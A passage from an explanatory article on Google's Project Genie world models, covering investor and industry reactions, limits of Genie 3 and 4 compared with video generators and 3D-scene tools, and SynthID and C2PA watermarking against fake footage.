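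Peters wrote that the shares rose again over the next few days, but the recovery seems to have been small or brief. The Game Business' *Take-Two CEO* put Take-Two's fall at 12% several days after the launch, and Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google's Project Genie isn't an industry killer* (2026) reported repeated losses across the industry in the following weeks. Sherwood News also mentions expensive memory chips and investors' wider habit of selling whatever a new AI tool seems to threaten, so Genie wasn't the only likely cause.

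Karl Slatoff, Take-Two's president, told investors on a 3 February earnings call that the technology was exciting but that "Genie is not a game engine", according to GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 publisher Take-Two responds to the Google AI*. He said making a world is a very small part of making a game, which also needs a story, missions and an emotional connection with the player. To him, Genie looked more like "procedurally generated interactive video".

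Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, said that world models' outputs were "unsuitable on their own for games that require consistent, repeatable player experiences". He wanted to bring them into Unity's engine, where developers could add fixed physics and rules. Stocktwits' *Unity Shares Tumble After Google Unveils AI World-Building Tool* quotes him as calling world models a "powerful accelerator" and saying that Unity's AI tools were designed to turn generated video into a first version of a game scene.

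If those tools work well, they would partly make up for the missing export option. A Project Genie user could download the video and have Unity's software build a scene from it. The software would have to generate anything the camera never showed, such as the back of a castle, and a developer would still have to write the game.

Slatoff and Bromberg were both defending companies whose share prices were falling, so their reassurances deserve some suspicion. Their technical points are easier to accept because Peters and Kulkarni had found the same weaknesses when they used Genie 3.

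### Might AI never catch up?

Peters expects AI tools for making games to improve, but says the results "might never close the gap from what humans can make". Many of his reasons are about Genie 3 or the January version of the app, and Google has since dealt with some of them.

| Peters's reason | What it concerns | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The worlds are silent | Genie 3 | Genie 4 generates sound |
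| There is little to do except wander | Genie 3 and the app | Users can type in events, but Google has announced no built-in goals or scores |
| The physics is sloppy and the environments are rudimentary | Genie 3 | Google says Genie 4 is more realistic |
| A session lasts 60 seconds | The app | About a minute with Genie 4 and up to three with Genie 3 |
| Users can't export a world to a game engine | The app | Google has announced no such export |
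| A good game needs engaging play, original art, writing and characters | Games in general | Sound and editing don't settle this |
| Games have more variables than video | Games in general | Sound and editing don't settle this |

Only the last two reasons could support a claim about what AI will never do. A product's faults in its first month are weak evidence of what its successors will be like, and Google added the missing sound within ten months.

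Genie 4 generates sounds such as leaves crunching underfoot and crowds cheering, and its characters can speak to the user. *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model can generate music. Users can describe the sound they want, and one of DeepMind's underwater prompts includes bubbling and gentle currents.

This answers Peters's complaint, but games also use sound to give information. Footsteps behind a player can be a warning, and a click can mean a lock has opened. These sounds help only if they match what is happening in the game and come at the right moment. DeepMind says the accuracy of real-time audio still needs work, so players may not be able to rely on them.

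Live editing gives users more to do, and AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reports that Genie 3 now also supports real-time events and "world chaining", which presumably connects one world to the next. If so, a chain of worlds could resemble a game's levels, though Google would still need a way to carry the player's key from one world to another.

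Editing alone does not create a challenge, because a player who can type "the door opens" doesn't need to find the key. Someone other than the player would have to control the events, as a game master does in a tabletop role-playing game. Gemini might be able to do this, since it already plans sequences of events for Genie 4, but Google has not announced such a mode.

One of DeepMind's own prompts shows how much is still missing. It describes a realistic ski run with arrows, route markers and "collectible coin-like targets". Genie 4 may be able to draw the coins, but DeepMind doesn't say whether anything counts how many the skier collects.

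A subscriber could test whether Genie 4 can follow a rule by asking for a locked door and a key. They would pick up the key before trying the door in ten sessions, and leave it on the floor in another ten. If the door opened about as often either way, the model would be generating a plausible door regardless of the key.

Peters's more general reasons are harder to answer. He points out that developers sometimes spend years getting a game's art, sound, writing and play to work together. Joost van Dreunen, who teaches the business of games at New York University, writes in *Engine failure* that established publishers have long experience of building worlds, and even theirs lose their appeal. So a more realistic Genie could still be dull.

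That is a good argument against expecting a world model to replace game studios soon, but it doesn't show that AI could never do the rest of the work. PC Gamer's *'We're actively embracing generative AI,' Take-Two boss says, after previously expressing skepticism* recalls an earlier argument that it might not, from Take-Two's chief executive, Strauss Zelnick. He argued that AI is "backward-looking" because it learns from existing data, while a hit has to be new. But human designers also learn from old games, and a person using an AI tool can supply the new idea. By February 2026, Zelnick hoped that AI would help his studios make more engaging games.

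Peters's prediction also covers all AI, and a world model is only one way to make a game with AI. About two weeks after the launch, Bromberg said Unity's upgraded AI would let developers "prompt full casual games into existence", according to PC Gamer's *Unity boss who once called out the idiocy of the metaverse* (2026). Language models can also write a game as ordinary code, and Anthropic's October 2026 rule against recreating existing games with Claude would have little purpose if they couldn't.

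A game made in either of these ways can keep track of the player's key and score from the start. It may still be boring, but not because of Genie 3's memory or controls. Peters's doubts therefore apply best to a world model used alone, which has no reliable record of what the player has done, even with sound and live editing.

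## How did it compare with video generators and other world models?

Project Genie gave users control that video generators don't offer, but its picture was less sharp and it could not go back and fix a mistake. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo turn a prompt into a finished clip, whereas Project Genie's users change the video with key presses while the model is still making it.

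Some other tools build a 3D scene first and keep it. Their worlds stay the same when the user looks back, though usually nothing in them moves.

### Finished clips and live video

Sora and Veo are diffusion models. In simplified form, they make a clip like this:

1. The model starts with random visual noise in place of every frame.
2. It removes a little of the noise from all the frames together, using the prompt as a guide.
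3. It repeats this until the frames are clear, and the user receives the clip.

Because the frames are generated together, the end of a clip can influence its beginning. If a desk with a mug on it appears in the first second and again in the seventh, the model can generate the same mug both times. Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* lists "last-frame control" as a feature of Veo 3.1, so a user can supply the final frame and have the model generate the frames leading up to it. Genie 3 can't generate towards a set ending in this way, because its frames depend on keys the user hasn't pressed yet.

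Genie 3 also can't revise what it has shown. If an object looks wrong, the user has already seen it, and later frames build on it. Someone using a video generator can discard bad clips and publish only a good one. A Project Genie user can also start again, but has to walk through the world a second time, and it may come out differently.

Speed also limits picture quality. If a video generator takes two minutes to make an eight-second clip at 24 frames a second, it spends about 625 milliseconds on each of the 192 frames, roughly 15 times as long as Genie 3 has. This is only an illustration, since the hardware may differ, but it helps explain why Genie 3 stayed at 720p when Veo could deliver clips in 4K, which has nine times as many pixels.

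Length is the exception, because even Project Genie's capped sessions lasted more than seven times as long as Veo 3's eight-second limit. TechRadar's *Watch this* had already contrasted Genie 3 with that limit in August 2025. A model that works on all the frames together has to process more at once as the clip gets longer, while Genie 3 adds new frames to those it has already generated.

Veo 3.1 can also extend a scene it has made. The new part has to follow from the old one, so a video generator used this way has some of Genie's problem with accumulating errors.

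### Was it just interactive video?

Slatoff called Genie "procedurally generated interactive video". "Interactive video" is accurate, since the user steers a stream of pictures, but "procedurally generated" is less apt. Game developers normally use that term for content that a program builds from rules they have written, such as the landscapes in *Minecraft*, whereas Genie 3 learned from examples.

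Road to VR's *Google's Project Genie Makes Real-time Explorable Virtual Worlds* also described the app as similar to image and video generators, but "a few steps further". Only the person at the keyboard could steer, and anyone who received a downloaded recording got an ordinary video clip.

Harper found Genie much more interactive than Sora. Users can walk around in Genie, which is enough to support his conclusion even without the typed changes he mentioned.

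Project Genie's interactivity is useful only to people who want to explore. Veo would have been more useful for a short film because it produces a sharper picture and a finished soundtrack. The Genie recording was silent and showed a user struggling to get through a doorway.

### Better than earlier AI worlds

Project Genie did better against earlier AI-made playable worlds. Harper wrote that AI-made clones of *Doom* and *Minecraft* had "almost no persistent tracking of environmental spaces", while Genie had a much more convincing sense of space. He doesn't name the clones, but two projects from 2024 fit his description.

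Another world model, Google's research project GameNGen, generated *Doom* as the player moved. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) notes that it ran in real time but at low resolution, and could produce only that game.

The other is Oasis, a *Minecraft*-like demo by Decart and the chip company Etched that anyone with Chrome could try. This is the demo whose world disappeared when Willison looked at the sky. Adding one extra mug, as Project Genie did in Bellan's test, is a much smaller error, and the improvement took a little over a year.

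These demos were also much narrower. In 2024, GameNGen and Oasis responded immediately but each imitated only one game, while Genie 2 could turn almost any picture into a world but ran too slowly to play live. Genie 3 combined the speed of GameNGen and Oasis with the variety of Genie 2.

Peters disliked much of what he made with Project Genie, but he wrote in The Verge that it was better than some AI worlds he had tried in 2025. His overall disappointment makes the compliment more believable. But he was comparing a new model with older demos from memory, so his remark doesn't show how Project Genie ranked among the tools available in January 2026.

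### Worlds stored in 3D

Gaussian splatting is stable because it stores the scene. Someone photographs a real place from many angles, usually taking dozens or hundreds of photographs, according to Starling Lab. Software then fills a virtual space with small, soft-edged blobs and adjusts their position, size, colour and transparency until the scene matches the photographs. To show a new view, a computer draws the same saved blobs from a different angle, so a mug in the scene is still there after an hour.

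The method works badly for anything the camera missed, such as the back of a cupboard. An ordinary splat also records only one moment, so a ball on the floor won't roll when a visitor bumps into it. Rivas and colleagues meant this second limitation when they contrasted Genie 3 with "static 3D snapshots".

Apple's SHARP makes a splat from a single photograph. Starling Lab's writer found that it added depth to what the photograph showed, and that the illusion broke once the viewer moved well outside the original frame. That limit can be an advantage for a journalist or archivist. With the Dorothea Lange photograph, SHARP would have let a viewer lean to one side of the shack, while Genie 3 let the writer turn around and see land that Lange never photographed.

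SHARP's scene contains much less invented material than Genie's, but it isn't a measurement of the real place. SHARP still has to estimate depth, and a small shift in viewpoint can reveal patches that the shack had hidden.

Marble comes from World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded. Like Genie, it can invent scenery beyond what a picture shows, but it makes a lasting 3D scene that users can export. Exporting would have addressed Peters's complaint that he couldn't take a Project Genie world into a game engine. A developer who wanted to add a character and a locked door to a Marble scene would still have to program them, but the engine would then keep track of both.

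| Tool | Starting material | If the user looks back | Movement in the scene | What the user can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Text or pictures | The viewer can't steer the camera | Anything the clip shows | A clip |
| Gaussian splatting | Many photographs of a real place | The scene is the same | Usually none | A 3D scene |
| SHARP | One photograph | The scene is the same, but covers little beyond the photograph | None | A 3D scene |
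| Marble | Text or pictures | The scene is the same | Usually none | A 3D scene or a video |
| Project Genie in January 2026 | Text or a picture | The scene is often the same | Characters and objects can move and react | A video |

The paint-trailing ball in Peters's test shows the trade-off. In a stored scene, the snowy field would have kept its shape, but the ball would have left a trail only if a programmer had written code for it. Genie 3 produced the ball and the trail without such code, but some of the paint later disappeared.

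A stored scene would also suit virtual reality better. Road to VR says headsets generally need to respond to a head movement within 20 milliseconds to avoid discomfort, while Genie 3 shows a new frame only about every 42 milliseconds, not counting network delay. A headset also needs a slightly different picture for each eye. A computer can draw a stored scene twice, but Genie would have to generate two videos consistent with each other.

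### The competition by late 2026

In February, Starling Lab listed several rivals to Project Genie. World Labs had begun selling developers access to Marble and had closed a $1 billion funding round. Odyssey, another company making interactive worlds, had a free demo on the web. Tencent's HunyuanWorld was open source, but users needed a computer with professional-grade hardware. HY-WorldPlay and lingbot-world were also open source, and people could run them themselves. Genie was an expensive option for anyone who just wanted to try an explorable world.

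Side-by-side tests since then have found no clear winner. In *WBench*, for example, Genie 3 ranked much higher for physics than for following movement commands, so a user who mainly wants to steer could reasonably choose a different model from one who mainly wants believable collisions.

Google has since brought its world models and video generators closer together. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, which Google says anchors the simulation in how the real world looks and behaves. Google recommends a fast version of Gemini Omni, called Gemini Omni Flash, to developers as their default video generator.

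The two products share technology, but people use them differently. Genie 4 users can act inside the scene instead of only watching it, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026).

Generating sound live has a drawback, though. らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026) quotes Google as saying that Genie 4's audio "adapts as the scene unfolds". A video generator can build up music before a crash because it generates the whole clip at once, but Genie 4 may be unable to predict a crash until the user steers into a wall.

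No independent test seems to have compared Genie 4 directly with Marble, Odyssey or the open-source models by early December 2026.

### Could a recorded walk pass for real footage?

The risk that worried Starling Lab existed before Project Genie, since Veo could already make fake footage with sound and a sharper picture. But Project Genie made it easy to produce a continuous minute of footage in which the camera moves freely and turns around, which viewers may find more convincing than an eight-second clip.

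Street View worlds, which Engadget covered in *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration and goes live*, make the problem more serious because viewers who recognize a street might be more likely to believe what appears to happen there.

Besides the missing metadata, Starling Lab's newsletter pointed to the lack of a C2PA manifest. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits to the file itself. Google calls these records Content Credentials. Starling Lab said that nothing in the file would help a viewer distinguish the walk from real footage.

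That broader statement is not true of Project Genie now. According to overfeed.news, Google said in November 2026 that all video and audio from the app carries the SynthID watermark. The watermark is a pattern in the pictures and sound, so a file can carry it without having any metadata. Starling Lab could therefore have been right about C2PA but wrong that the file contained no clue.

It is less clear whether Project Genie already used SynthID in January. Google's launch announcement and help page for Project Genie don't mention it. Google already had the technology, since AI Singapore's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), a repost of a DeepMind article, says that Google was adding the watermark to every frame of Veo's videos.

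Anyone who kept an unedited video from January could now check it for SynthID. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone platform in October for identifying media from Google and its industry partners. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the detector is open to everyone and that the partners include OpenAI and Nvidia. If the detector finds SynthID in a January download, Starling Lab's broader claim was already wrong when the newsletter made it.

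Google's SynthID watermark survives common edits such as compression and cropping, according to gen-ai.news. A C2PA record can give a fuller history, but it may be lost if a website removes metadata or somebody films the screen. Google says images and videos from its Gemini app carry both, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*, but Google mentions only SynthID in its November statement about Project Genie.

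Both marks help only people who check for them. The same article reports that Google now lets Gemini users turn off the visible AI label, leaving only the hidden marks. Someone who saw a Dust Bowl scene on social media would have to suspect it was AI-generated and upload it to a detector to find the marks.

Even then, a historian could not use SynthID to determine which parts of the scene came from Lange's photograph. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that a detected watermark means Google's AI made or edited "all or part" of the file. The company's guide to checking videos adds that Gemini can identify which seconds contain AI material. In a Genie recording that would be every second, because the model generates the shack seen in the photograph and the invented land behind it in the same way.

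A negative SynthID result doesn't show that footage is real, because someone could avoid SynthID by using a world model without it, such as an open-source model that runs on a private computer.
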